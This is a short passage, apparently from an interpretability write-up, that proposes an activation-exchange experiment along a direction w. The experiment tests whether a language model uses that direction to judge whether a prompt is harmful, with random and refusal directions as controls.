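where $w$ has length one. This gives the harmless prompt exactly the harmful prompt's score along $w$ and changes nothing else, so the push is never larger than a difference that occurs between real prompts. If the model then judged the harmless request to be harmful, and the same exchange along random directions and the refusal direction had no such effect, that would be good evidence that the model uses $w$ to judge harm. Running it with both the mean difference and the Fisher direction would also fill a gap, since the reply test has so far covered only the mean difference.
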